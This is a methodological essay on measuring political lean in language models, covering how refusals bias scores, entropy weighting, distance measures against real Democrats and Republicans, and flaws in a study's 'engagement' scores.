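Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests and gets 45 valid answers, of which 30 are Democratic-coded, 10 Republican-coded and 5 neutral. The directional score is Democratic-coded answers minus Republican-coded answers, divided by valid answers. The result depends on what the researcher assumes about the other 55 requests.

| Treatment of the 55 missing answers | Calculation | Score |
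|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | (30 − 10) / 45 | 0.44 |
| Count them as neutral | (30 − 10) / 100 | 0.20 |
| Assume all would have been Republican-coded | (30 − 65) / 100 | −0.35 |
| Assume all would have been Democratic-coded | (85 − 10) / 100 | 0.75 |

The score of 0.44 describes the answers the model gave. If a refusal favours neither party, the score of 0.20 describes the average across all requests, so it suits claims about what users receive. Neither score establishes what the model would choose if it always answered. The data alone show only that its score would then fall between −0.35 and 0.75, a range that includes a clear lean in either direction.

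If the score on valid answers is $s$ and the response rate is $r$, the range is

$$rs-(1-r)\quad\text{to}\quad rs+(1-r)$$

A model that scores 0.44 must answer more than about 69% of requests for its range of possible scores to exclude zero. At 76%, the average for Peng and colleagues' open-weight models, the range is 0.10 to 0.58, so the model leans Democratic whatever the missing answers would have been. At 45%, the average for their closed models, the range includes zero, so we can't tell which way the model leans.

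These limits are deliberately pessimistic, since the 55 missing answers would be unlikely to all favour one party. If the researcher assumes a split no more uneven than 70% to 30%, the range narrows to between −0.02 and 0.42. That assumption needs support, for instance from the model's answers to reworded versions of the same items. Readers can apply their own assumption if the researcher publishes all four counts (30, 10, 5 and 55).

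A finding can hold even when refusals leave a wide range of possible results. Mistral Large refused 42% of Barmettler's short Romansh questions and answered yes to 82% of the rest, about 28 questions. Counting every refusal as a no would lower the yes rate to about 48%, and counting them all as yes would raise it to about 90%. Even the lower figure is above the 17% rate for the same questions in German.

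The problem is small when few answers are missing. Törnberg and Schimmel left out unreadable replies, and their least Democratic model was closer to Democrats on 57% of the poll items. If that model failed to answer at the average rate of 6.8%, the true share would be between 53% and 60%. But one model could account for most of the failures, so a study should report the rate for each model.

Filling in missing answers with a fixed value is common but easy to misread. On the Smartvote questionnaire, Barmettler coded unreadable answers as 50, midway between no (0) and yes (100), then repeated the analysis with 0, 25, 75 and 100. The models' positions still differed significantly from the average member of parliament's each time. This check is useful but doesn't cover the worst case for political lean, because a yes is left-wing on some items and right-wing on others. Setting every missing answer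 to yes therefore moves the score in both directions. A stricter test would fill in the right-wing answer to each item.

Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questionnaire, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 83.6%. Excluding them limits how much missing answers can distort the results for the remaining 66 models, but it leaves out the models most inclined to refuse.

### When refusals depend on the question

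Leaving out refusals is harmless if they are unrelated to the side the model would have taken, but otherwise it can create a lean in the score. Suppose a model would give Democratic-coded answers to 50 items and Republican-coded answers to another 50, but refuses to answer the second 50. Its score is 1 on the valid answers, but would be 0 if it answered everything.

Several studies found that refusals varied with the subject. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how voters saw the presidential candidates in 2024, and Claude 3 Haiku declined for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. *Poli-Bias* compared responses to paired versions of a prompt, and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused exactly one version in 18% of pairs. Neither task used survey items about the model's own preference, so these results don't measure how often one-sided refusal distorts a lean score.

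The rest of the prompt can also affect how often a model answers. In one experiment in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), several models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often gave no answer in the control conditions. The older Mixtral-style model, listed in the study as Mistral 8x7B, failed more often when the prompt mentioned the parties. A researcher who adds a sentence to a question and sees the score change should therefore compare only the items the model answered both times, to check whether its answers changed or it merely answered a different set of items.

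### Filling the gaps with a character

When a model refused the direct question, Peng and colleagues used a role-play character called STAN as a fallback, and they coded an item as missing only if both prompts failed. This brings role-play into some models' scores more than others', because the more often a model refuses the direct question, the more of its score can come from the character.

They defended the substitution by comparing each model's topic scores under the two prompts. Most models had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Cosine similarity treats two lists of scores as arrows and measures how closely they point the same way:

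$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

When all the scores are positive, the cosine similarity between two lists of scores is always positive, even if the lists follow opposite patterns. Suppose a model scores (4, 3, 4, 3) on four topics with the direct prompt and (3, 4, 3, 4) when answering as a character. Each list is high where the other is low, so their correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is 48/50, or 0.96.

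Using a plus or minus sign to show which party a score favours would not fix the check if those scores were in the same list as the engagement scores, which run up to 5. Suppose a model has Peng and colleagues' average engagement scores on the five less divisive topics, and switches from 0.5 towards the Democrats to 0.5 towards the Republicans on all four divisive ones. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores would still be 0.97. Their correlation, or the average difference on each topic, would be more informative.

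Even a better statistic could not settle the matter, because the character's answers enter the score only on questions where the model gave no direct answer to compare them with. Agreement on the questions a model answers is weak evidence of agreement on the ones it refuses.

It is also unclear how much the character helped, since response rates did not differ significantly by prompt type. The two prompts could still have drawn answers to different questions. If each drew answers to 66% of questions, together they would cover 88% if their failures were unrelated, but only 66% if both failed on the same questions. A researcher who wants more answers can repeat the direct question with a firmer instruction and no role, and report the extra answers separately.

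### Estimating avoidance before lean

Wachter and colleagues measure avoidance in its own right. They wrote 105 statements on social and economic issues, such as "Abortion should be illegal", and revised them after a review by eight experts and peers. They then asked six models how far they agreed with each one, 105 times per model, and let them answer freely. Another model, Mistral Small, sorted the replies into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer".

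Their analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The avoidance stage gives the probability that a model avoids statement $i$:

$$P(\text{avoid}_i)=\frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements, and $\beta_i$ is the level of that tendency at which it would avoid this statement half the time. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the probability changes around that level. With a weight of 2, a model half a unit above $\beta_i$ avoids the statement 73% of the time, and one half a unit below avoids it 27% of the time. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a slip, because the formula would then give impossible probabilities.)

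The lean stage uses only the replies that took a position. Wachter and colleagues first reversed the coding of left-leaning statements, so that a higher category always means a more right-wing answer. In its standard form, the model then takes two neighbouring categories and gives the probability that a reply in one of them is in the higher one:

$$P(\text{higher}\mid\text{either})=\frac{e^{a_i(\lambda-b_{ij})}}{1+e^{a_i(\lambda-b_{ij})}}$$

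Here $\lambda$ is the model's position from left to right, $a_i$ is the weight of statement $i$, and $b_{ij}$ is the position at which the categories on either side of a boundary are equally likely. Each boundary has its own $b_{ij}$, so the method needn't assume that the step from "disagree" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Statements that separate left from right more cleanly count for more, whereas a directional score weights all statements equally.

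To calibrate the scale, Wachter and colleagues trained a liberal and a conservative version of both ChatGPT 3.5 and the small model Llama 3.2 1B. These four versions avoided between 0.4% and 12.6% of the statements, compared with 55.0% for the unmodified Llama and 92.6% for the unmodified ChatGPT. When the unmodified models took a position, they fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested.

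The avoidance result undercuts some claims of lean. If ChatGPT 3.5 takes no position on nine statements in ten when it can answer freely, a score from forced choices doesn't describe what its users normally read. But a model that avoids a question may still have a lean on it. ChatGPT's position is based on roughly 820 of its 11,025 replies, and the method cannot recover the answers it didn't give. Because each statement has its own parameters, the lean stage can allow for a model that answers only certain statements, but not for one that answers a statement when its reply would be liberal and avoids the same statement when its reply would be conservative.

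The five reply categories also lack a neutral option. A balanced essay had to go under "prefer not to answer" or into a category that didn't fit, so the 92.6% probably includes both refusals and essays that discussed the statement at length.

A position between the two trained versions is also weak evidence of moderation. The trained versions are artificial partisans, and they also ran with a standing instruction to reflect liberal or conservative values. If the conservative version were more extreme, the unmodified model would look further left even if its answers stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of baselines strongly affects the outcome, and describe their work as a pilot study. Real respondents could replace the trained versions, because people also skip survey questions. Fitting both stages to the recorded responses of Democrats and Republicans would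 place a model's avoidance and lean on scales based on real voters.

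## Scoring partisan lean

Researchers can score a model's valid answers by labeling each one Democratic, Republican or neutral and counting the labels, or by measuring how far the answers are from those of real Democrats and Republicans. The two methods sometimes give different results for which party a model is closer to.

### Counting coded answers

Peng and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal version 2026) scored partisan lean by counting labels. They asked each of their 19 divisive questions ten times. Two questions are about the presidential race, three are about immigration, four are about abortion, and ten are about which party would handle an issue better.

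*Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, lists the value of every answer option. A Democratic-coded answer scores +1, a Republican-coded answer −1 and a neutral answer 0. The directional score, $d$, is the average of these scores.

Suppose a model answers the three immigration items ten times each, and 18 answers are Democratic-coded, 6 Republican-coded and 6 neutral. Its directional score is (18 − 6)/30, or 0.40.

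The coding does not account for how strong an answer is. When Yang and colleagues asked Mixtral whether the number of agents on the Mexican border should change, it chose "Increased somewhat" and added that a drastic increase might not be necessary. That answer scores −1, the same as "Increased a lot". The coding also depends on the researchers' judgement about which answers belong to which party. For example, if a model replies that the statement "a fetus is a person with rights" describes its views "somewhat well", Yang and colleagues count the answer as neutral, though many readers would take it as mild agreement.

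### Weighting by entropy

Peng and colleagues wanted their score to reflect how consistent a model is as well as which side it favours. They measured consistency with entropy, which is zero when all the answers fall into one category and highest when they are spread evenly:

$$H=-\sum_{c} p_c\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in category $c$. With three categories the maximum is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The entropy-weighted score shrinks the directional score as entropy rises:

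$$B=d\left(1-\frac{H}{\ln 3}\right)$$

The entropy formula in the preprint is missing its minus sign. Without it, entropy would be negative and the weighting would enlarge scores instead of shrinking them. A model with 80% Democratic-coded and 20% neutral answers would score 1.16, above the scale's maximum of 1.

The table gives both scores for three sets of 30 answers.

| Democratic / Republican / neutral | Directional score | Entropy as a share of its maximum | Entropy-weighted score |
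|---|---|---|---|
| 18 / 6 / 6 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 10 / 0 / 20 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 18 / 12 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The weighting reverses the order of the first two sets. The model with 18 Democratic-coded answers has the higher directional score, but it loses nearly 90% of that score because its answers span all three categories. The model with 10 Democratic-coded answers gives no Republican-coded answers and keeps more than 40% of its score. This result is defensible if we care most about whether a model ever gives answers coded for the other party.

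The third set's result is harder to defend, because a model can give fewer Republican answers and get a less Democratic entropy-weighted score. If the model with 18 Democratic-coded and 12 Republican-coded answers changes six of the Republican ones to neutral, its directional score doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. But its entropy-weighted score falls from 0.08 to 0.05 because its answers are more spread out.

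### Consistency within an item and across items

Pooling all of a model's answers before calculating entropy also combines two kinds of variation. A model may answer the same item differently from run to run, or it may answer every item consistently but side with different parties on different items. If each item has the same number of answers, the pooled entropy is the sum of two parts:

$$H_{\text{pooled}}=\underbrace{\overline{H}_{\text{within}}}_{\text{variation between runs}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{variation between items}}$$

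The first part is the average entropy of the answers to a single item. The second measures how much knowing the item helps predict the answer.

Suppose two models each answer ten items ten times. Model A gives the Democratic-coded answer every time on seven items and the Republican-coded answer every time on the other three. Model B gives the Democratic-coded answer in seven runs out of ten on every item. Both have a directional score of 0.40 and an entropy-weighted score of 0.18, but all of model A's entropy comes from differences between items, and all of model B's comes from differences between runs. Counting only the entropy from differences between runs would raise model A's entropy-weighted score to 0.40 and leave model B's at 0.18.

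Real models seem to resemble model A more. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to stick with one candidate in the presidential race, and 12 of the 34 models they charted chose the Democrat every time. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six newer models 500 partisan items four times each at a temperature of 1.0, and the models usually picked the same letter all four times. The weighting may therefore penalise models mainly for taking different sides on different issues, rather than for answering inconsistently.

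A score of zero is as ambiguous here as on the Political Compass Test, since it can come from neutral answers, random answers or firm positions that cancel out. Entropy weighting adds to the ambiguity by pushing small leans towards zero. A model with 40% Democratic-coded, 30% Republican-coded and 30% neutral answers has a directional score of 0.10 but an entropy-weighted score of 0.001.

Reporting entropy next to the directional score would identify a model that always chooses the neutral option, because its entropy is zero. Readers also need the results for each item to distinguish random answers from firm but opposing ones.

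### What 41 models scored

The 41 models with enough valid answers scored between −0.39 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.23. Peng and colleagues classed 12 models as centre-right, 19 as centre-left and 10 as left. No model was classed as right, but the lowest score was just above the −0.4 cut-off.

The weighting compresses the middle of the scale, so the word "centre" understates these leans. A model that gave Republican-coded answers five times out of six and Democratic-coded answers one time in six would score −0.39 and count as centre-right, although its directional score would be −0.67. A model that never chose a neutral option would have to give about three Democratic-coded answers for every Republican-coded one to reach even the mean of 0.23.

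The scheme also has no category for models without a clear lean. It labels a model at −0.01 centre-right and one at 0.01 centre-left, though given the standard errors worked out earlier, 19 items are too few to distinguish them. The weighting never changes the sign of a score, so 12 models did give more Republican-coded than Democratic-coded answers. We can't tell from the labels how many of those 12 would still do so with a different sample of questions.

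The ten items on which party handles issues better can also lower a score. Suppose a model gives the Democratic-coded answer to all nine other items and "No difference" to these ten. Its directional score would be 0.47 and its entropy-weighted score 0.18. Without the ten items, both scores would be 1.00. Keeping them but averaging within each topic first would give a directional score of 0.75.

A model might say "No difference" because its developer trained it not to praise one party over another, even if its answers on policy consistently favour one side. These ten items should therefore have their own score. Readers could then see whether a model avoids endorsing parties, taking positions on policy, or both.

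### Region, size and openness

Peng and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's lean and its region of origin, its size or whether its weights are open. They suggest that how developers train their models and the institutions they work in matter more. That may be right, but they did not test this explanation, because none of the characteristics they compared directly measures how a developer trained a model.

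The sample is also too small and uneven for these null results to rule out much. All five European models came from one company, Mistral AI, and both Middle Eastern models belong to the Falcon family, so comparing regions partly means comparing a few developers. The breakdowns by region and openness add up to only 34 models, although 41 have scores.

The earlier version of the study by Yang and colleagues did report differences between regions. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 1 is fully Democratic, American models averaged 0.58, Middle Eastern models 0.63, Chinese models 0.69 and European models 0.71. These averages used the coded answers without entropy weighting. The two versions don't necessarily conflict, because a large difference between averages can still be statistically unclear when one group has two models and another has five.

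Only the 30 open-weight models had published parameter counts. With 30 models, a simple test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 between size and lean about 80% of the time, but a correlation of 0.3 only about a third of the time. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a strong relationship but weak evidence against a modest one.

Other evidence suggests that larger models lean further left. Yang and colleagues found that larger models gave more Democratic-coded answers on the items about handling issues, though they caution that their trends were not always significant. *Large Means Left* (2025) used Wahl-O-Mat to compare open models with German parties and found that every model leaned left, and that more powerful models leaned further left. A better test would compare sizes within one family, such as the Qwen2 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Comparing across families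 mixes the effect of size with the effects of each developer's data and training.

The evidence on whether open and closed models differ is also mixed. Barmettler found no significant difference between them on the Swiss questionnaire (p = 0.87), and none by geographic origin (p = 0.87). But Sakhawat and colleagues report that closed models averaged 4.54 on the SapplyValues scale of cultural progressivism and open models 2.58. Their p-value, below 10⁻²⁵, is only possible if they treated ten runs of the same model as ten separate observations. Counting each model once would make the evidence much weaker, but the gap would probably still be significant if the two groups were of similar size. Cultural progressivism is narrower than partisan lean, so closed models could be more progressive on culture without being much more Democratic overall.

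### Why other audits find fewer models on the right

Peng and colleagues placed 29% of their models on the Republican side of zero, while other audits rarely place any model on the right. The audits by Törnberg and Schimmel, Barmettler, and Sakhawat and colleagues, described earlier, placed all or nearly all of their models left of centre. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* found leading models to be left-leaning or centrist. *IssueBench* (2025), which examined models' writing on political issues, found a Democratic lean in every model on the 20 issues where voters' positions were available.

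The studies' results may differ partly because they put zero in different places. On Peng and colleagues' scale, zero means equal numbers of Democratic-coded and Republican-coded answers. In Törnberg and Schimmel's poll comparison, the dividing line is the point equally far from the two parties' supporters. If a model wants slightly more border agents, Peng and colleagues code that answer as Republican, even if many Democrats want the same.

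The questions also differ. In 12 of Peng and colleagues' 19 items, the model chooses between parties or candidates, whereas the Political Compass Test covers values and policies. A model may respond to "Which party is better on crime?" differently than to a question about prison sentences. Still, the items that name parties can't explain the whole difference. On the presidential race, 26 of the 34 models preferred the Democrat and five preferred Trump, which is about as Democratic as the overall result.

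Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose Trump every time, which looks odd because other models from the same families preferred the Democrat. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a valid answer to only 44% of the direct requests, so more than half of its answers across the study probably came from the role-play fallback. Its votes for Trump may therefore partly reflect the character it was asked to play, which was told to avoid norms.

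The age of the models could also matter, but it is unlikely to explain the 12 centre-right results on its own. Yang and colleagues found that the average score on the presidential race fell from above 0.5 for models released up to March 2024 to around 0.2 for later ones. If that trend had continued, today's models would be close to neutral or Republican, but Törnberg and Schimmel found a left lean in every model they tested in April 2026.

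Most of Peng and colleagues' items come from a survey with recorded human answers, so we could test how the zero point affects the results by scoring the same model answers against those of real Democrats and Republicans. This would show how many of the 12 models stay on the Republican side.

### Measuring the distance to each party

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed the method needed to test for partisan lean. They took 1,498 questions from 15 American Trends Panel surveys, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the same questions, without a persona in the main test, and recorded the probability of each answer option. After excluding refusals, they compared each model's distribution of answers with each group's.

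They needed a measure that takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that answers "A fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "Not at all". Many standard measures treat both models as equally wrong, because neither shares any answers with the group. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far along the scale people's answers would have to move, on average, to match the model's. With $N$ options in order, and dividing by the largest possible distance, it is

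$$W(P,Q)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i-q_i)\right|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of the two distributions that fall on option $i$. The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose a question has four options. Democrats choose them at rates of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and Republicans at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A model always chooses the second option. Democrats who chose the first or third option are one step from the model's answer, and those who chose the fourth are two steps away. The average for Democrats is 0.50 + 0.15 + 2 × 0.05, or 0.75 steps. Dividing by the maximum of three steps gives a distance of 0.25. For Republicans, the average is 0.10 + 0.30 + 2 × 0.40, or 1.2 steps, and the distance is 0.40. The model is closer to the Democrats by 0.15.

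Other ways of answering the question give these distances:

| The model's answers | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans | Republican distance minus Democratic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Always the second option | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Always the third option | 0.45 | 0.27 | −0.18 |
| Each option equally often | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

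Three of these models are equally far from the Democrats, though one takes the most Democratic position available and another answers at random. A researcher therefore needs the distance to both parties. Even with both distances, the random model appears to lean Republican, because in this example the average Republican is nearer the middle of the scale than the average Democrat. If one party's supporters are nearer the middle on most questions, a model that answers at random will appear to lean towards that party. Researchers can check for this by calculating a random responder's score from the human data and reporting it next to the models' scores.

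### Why the distances need comparing

Santurkar and colleagues report alignment, which is 1 minus the average distance, so a higher number means a closer match. Their results show why it is risky to look at one group alone:

| Model | Alignment with conservatives | Alignment with liberals |
|---|---|---|
| ada, a base model | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback | 0.683 | 0.721 |

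The model trained on human feedback was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but the base model, ada, was even closer to liberals. Anyone who compared only the models' closeness to liberals would conclude that ada was the more liberal model.

The main reason is probably that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while liberals disagree among themselves. A model that always gives the same answer cannot exactly match a divided group. In the four-option example, it could get no closer to the Democrats than 0.25. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers towards its most common one, text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates much better. A model with a low alignment score may therefore be leaving out minority views within a party rather than opposing the party.

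The overall scores also concealed differences between topics. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion.

Törnberg and Schimmel used the same distance on newer models but summarised it as the share of items on which each model was closer to Democrats. This share is easy to explain, but it gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. In the four-option example, always choosing the first option and always choosing the second both count as one item closer to Democrats, though the margins are 0.42 and 0.15. A share of 50% is also not necessarily neutral, for the same reason that a random responder can appear to lean.

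In their main test, Törnberg and Schimmel collected one answer per item, so each model's distribution was a single option. This mattered little. When they repeated the test, the distance to Democrats on a given item typically varied by about 0.02, and usually not at all.

### When coding and distance disagree

Comparing a model's answers with those of real respondents avoids having to decide which answers belong to which party. In the earlier question about border agents, the five options, from "Increased a lot" to "Decreased a lot", might attract the following shares, which are invented for illustration.

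| | Increased a lot | Increased somewhat | Kept the same | Decreased somewhat | Decreased a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 15% | 40% | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| Republicans | 75% | 18% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

A model that always answers "Increased somewhat" is slightly closer to the Democrats (a distance of 0.18) than to the Republicans (0.21). Peng and colleagues' coding would still score it −1, the strongest possible Republican score for that item. If real opinion looked like this, the coding would make some models look more Republican than they are, which could help explain the 12 centre-right results.

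Distance scores treat each step along the scale as equally large, so moving from "Increased somewhat" to "Kept the same" counts as much as moving from "Increased somewhat" to "Increased a lot". Options such as "About the same" are hard to place when they come at the end of a list. Santurkar and colleagues put them at the average position of the other options, which seems reasonable but is also an assumption.

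A distance also doesn't show whether a model lies between the parties or beyond one of them. *IssueBench* found that on 10 of its 20 issues, models were more extreme than the voters of either party, mostly in the progressive direction. Calling such a model "closer to Democrats" is accurate but leaves out that most Democrats would not go as far. A researcher can show where the model lies by giving the average positions of the model, Democrats and Republicans on the same scale.

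| Score | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Directional score | The balance between Democratic-coded and Republican-coded answers | Strength of answers and the views of real partisans |
| Entropy-weighted score | The same balance, reduced when answers are spread out | Strength, real partisans' views, and whether the spread is between items or between runs |
| Share of items closer to Democrats | Which party's supporters are nearer on each item | How much nearer they are |
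| Difference between the two distances | How much nearer one party is, taking account of strong and mild answers | Whether the model lies between the parties or beyond one of them |

For a claim about partisan lean in the United States, the difference between the two distances is usually the best main score because it uses real partisans' answers and retains the most information. The directional score is a reasonable substitute when there are no human answers to compare with, provided the researcher publishes the coding. The entropy-weighted score is harder to justify as a main score because moving away from the Republicans can make a model look less Democratic. If a study publishes how often each model chose each option on each item, readers can calculate the two coded scores, and the distances too where human answers exist.

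## Measuring political engagement

A lean score doesn't measure how much importance a model gives an issue. Suppose two models both give answers that favour stricter climate policy, but one rates climate change as extremely important and the other as slightly important. They would get the same lean score on the policy item but would give users different ideas about what deserves attention.

Peng and colleagues proposed a second score to capture this kind of difference. They cited political communication research on how ideology shapes the problems people prioritise as well as the sides they take. They also noted that people ask chatbots about many subjects besides the most divisive ones, so they chose five topics they considered less polarised and scored the models' political engagement with each.

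| Topic | Items | Example | Points in the appendix | Mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 2 | How worried are you about global warming? | 4 for "Very worried" down to 1 for "Not at all worried" | 3.15 (0.98) |
| Discrimination | 2 | How much discrimination do Muslims face in the US? | 5 for "A great deal" down to 1 for "None at all" | 3.51 (0.80) |
| Foreign policy | 3 | Do you favour giving weapons to Ukraine? | 5 for "Strongly favor" down to 1 for "Strongly oppose" | 3.41 (0.61) |
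| Misinformation | 5 | Did Trump or Biden legitimately win in 2020? | True or false, for a total from 0 to 5 | 2.75 (1.32) |
| Most important problem | 11 | How important is crime? | 5 for "Extremely important" down to 1 for "Not at all important" | 4.50 (0.42) |

The main text and the appendix describe two of these scores differently. The main text puts climate concern on a five-point scale, but both climate items in the appendix have four options. A mean of 3.15 is slightly above "Somewhat worried" on a four-point scale and close to the midpoint of a five-point one. The main text also describes the last topic as an open question, scored by the number of problems the model names, but the appendix lists eleven issues to rate. A mean of 4.50 could therefore be an average of four or five problems per reply, or a rating halfway between "Very important" and "Extremely important". The ratings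 seem more likely, because the appendix gives the wording and points for each one.

### What the items measure

The other climate item asks "How sure are you that global warming is not happening?" As printed, it gives 4 points for "Extremely sure" and 1 for "Not at all sure", so certainty that there is no warming counts as concern about it. If the topic score is the average of the two items, it comes out like this:

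| Respondent | Sure it is not happening | Worried | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried believer | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Unworried denier | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Certain there is no warming, yet very worried | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Someone who believes in global warming and someone who denies it get the same score, while someone whose answers contradict each other gets the highest score. Survey researchers normally separate believers from deniers. *Climate Change in the American Mind, April 2022*, from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, counted people who were sure that warming is happening and people who were sure that it is not as opposite groups.

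Peng and colleagues may have reversed the item before averaging and printed the wrong coding. Under the printed coding, a mean of 3.15 would require the two items to add up to 6.3 on average. Even if every model were very worried, the average model would also have to be more than somewhat sure that warming isn't happening, which is hard to believe. Still, anyone who uses the coding in the appendix will get a score that can't distinguish models that believe warming is happening from models that deny it.

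The foreign policy items have a different fault, which reversing the points wouldn't fix. They ask whether the United States should give weapons to Ukraine, military assistance to Israel and humanitarian assistance to Palestinians in Gaza, so the answers show a model's positions, not its engagement. A model that strongly opposes arming Ukraine may treat the war as just as important as a model that strongly favours it, but it gets 1 point instead of 5. A model that strongly favours military assistance to Israel and strongly opposes the other two policies averages 2.33, so it appears less engaged than a model that answers "Neither favor nor oppose" every time, which averages 3.

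The discrimination items measure beliefs about how much discrimination exists, which are closer to factual judgments than to concern. Someone can believe that Muslims face a great deal of discrimination without caring about it.

The misinformation score has two problems. First, the models' mean of 2.75 is only about one standard error above 2.5, the average expected from guessing on all five items. It seems unlikely that models such as GPT-4o were guessing who won the 2020 election, so the low mean may reflect how Peng and colleagues handled missing answers or converted replies into points. Second, the score depends partly on which party a model favors. Under their answer key, a model that always picks the statement friendlier to Democrats gets two items right, while one that always favors Republicans gets three.

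The importance ratings come closest to measuring engagement, but nearly all the models rated nearly every issue as important. A model that rates all eleven issues as extremely important hasn't prioritised any of them. Averaging a model's ratings also hides which issues it rates as more important than others. If one model gives climate change 5 and illegal immigration 3, and another does the reverse, both average 4.

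### How engagement in people differs

Political scientists usually mean something different by engagement than Peng and colleagues do. Peng and colleagues took most of their items from the ANES (2024) pilot questionnaire, but none from its block labelled "ENGAGE". The questions in that block cover how interested people are in the campaigns, how many days a week they talk about politics, and whether they have donated to a candidate or joined a protest.

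Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, also measured what people do. They sorted 5,393 adults into four groups by 19 kinds of participation, including voting, volunteering and following the news. The most active group, 9% of adults, was 57% Democratic and 41% Republican, counting people who lean towards a party. Neither party dominated any of the four groups, so this kind of participation is only loosely tied to party. We can't assume the same of Peng and colleagues' score, because it is built from beliefs and policy positions.

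People also often express concern about an issue without acting on it. In *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by the George Mason centre and Yale, 49% of registered voters thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress, but only 10% had contacted officials in the past year to urge action on it. A model can't vote, donate or protest, so researchers can't simply copy the measures used for people. "Engagement" in a model's survey answers can only mean what those answers express, such as worry or importance, and it's clearer to use those specific terms.

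### Party gaps on the "less polarised" topics

Climate change is one of the most partisan subjects in American politics. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports on a question very close to Peng and colleagues' worry item. In March 2026, 6% of Republicans said they worried a great deal about global warming, a record low for them, while the Democratic figure has averaged 69% since 2017. In *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, Kennedy and Pula (2026) found similar partisan gaps on whether climate change is a big problem, whether it is doing harm and what causes it.

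The size of the gap on Ukraine depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans Have Become Less Confident in Trump's Decision-Making on Ukraine* (2026) asked whether the United States was giving Ukraine enough support. Kyiv Post reported that the survey also asked whether the war was important to people personally.

| Survey answer in spring 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
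|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is mostly due to human activity | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| Climate change is a very big problem for the country | 63% | 14% | 49 |
| Climate change is harming people in the US a great deal or quite a bit | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| The US gives Ukraine too little support | 50% | 11% | 39 |
| The war in Ukraine is important to me personally | 62% | 49% | 13 |

The gap in position on Ukraine is three times the gap in importance. Peng and colleagues scored the position as engagement, so their foreign policy score probably includes some partisan lean that a question about importance would have excluded. Positions on Ukraine can also change quickly. YouGov (2026) found that 37% of Republicans wanted to reduce or stop military aid in April 2026, down from 60% in March 2025.

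Even on climate change, some questions hardly divide the parties. In the 2026 George Mason and Yale survey, 95% of liberal Democrats and 85% of conservative Republicans supported paying farmers to help their soil store carbon. But 84% of liberal Democrats and 11% of conservative Republicans said global warming should be a high priority. A researcher should therefore check the party gap for each item, as with the items for the lean score, rather than label a whole topic as less polarised.

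Peng and colleagues' design shows how unstable the labels "highly polarised" and "less polarised" are. The lean items about which party handles an issue better cover ten issues, and all ten are also among the eleven that the models rate for importance. Climate change, Gaza, Ukraine and anti-Muslim bias therefore count as highly polarised in one score and less polarised in the other. Peng and colleagues gave climate change and foreign policy as examples of less polarised issues in the preprint's abstract, but only foreign policy in the abstract of the 2026 journal version. They don't explain the change there, though it fits the polling on climate.

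### Sorting 34 models into four groups

Peng and colleagues had enough valid answers to give 34 models a score on all five topics. They then used hierarchical clustering, which in its usual form starts with every model in a group of its own. The program merges the two most similar groups, then the next two, and continues until only one is left. The researcher decides at which stage to stop, and they chose four groups:

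| Group | Models | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Concerned About Misinformation | 11 | Most accurate on the factual items, and worried about climate change |
| Balanced Progressives | 9 | High scores on climate and foreign policy, moderate on the rest |
| Low Engagement on Global Issues | 9 | Low scores on climate, foreign policy and accuracy |
| Social Justice Oriented | 5 | Very high scores on discrimination |

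The names imply more than the items can support. "Highly Concerned About Misinformation" means that a model answered factual questions correctly, but the items didn't measure concern. "Low Engagement on Global Issues" could describe a model that firmly opposes military aid. "Progressives" implies a political direction, although the measure was supposed to be separate from direction.

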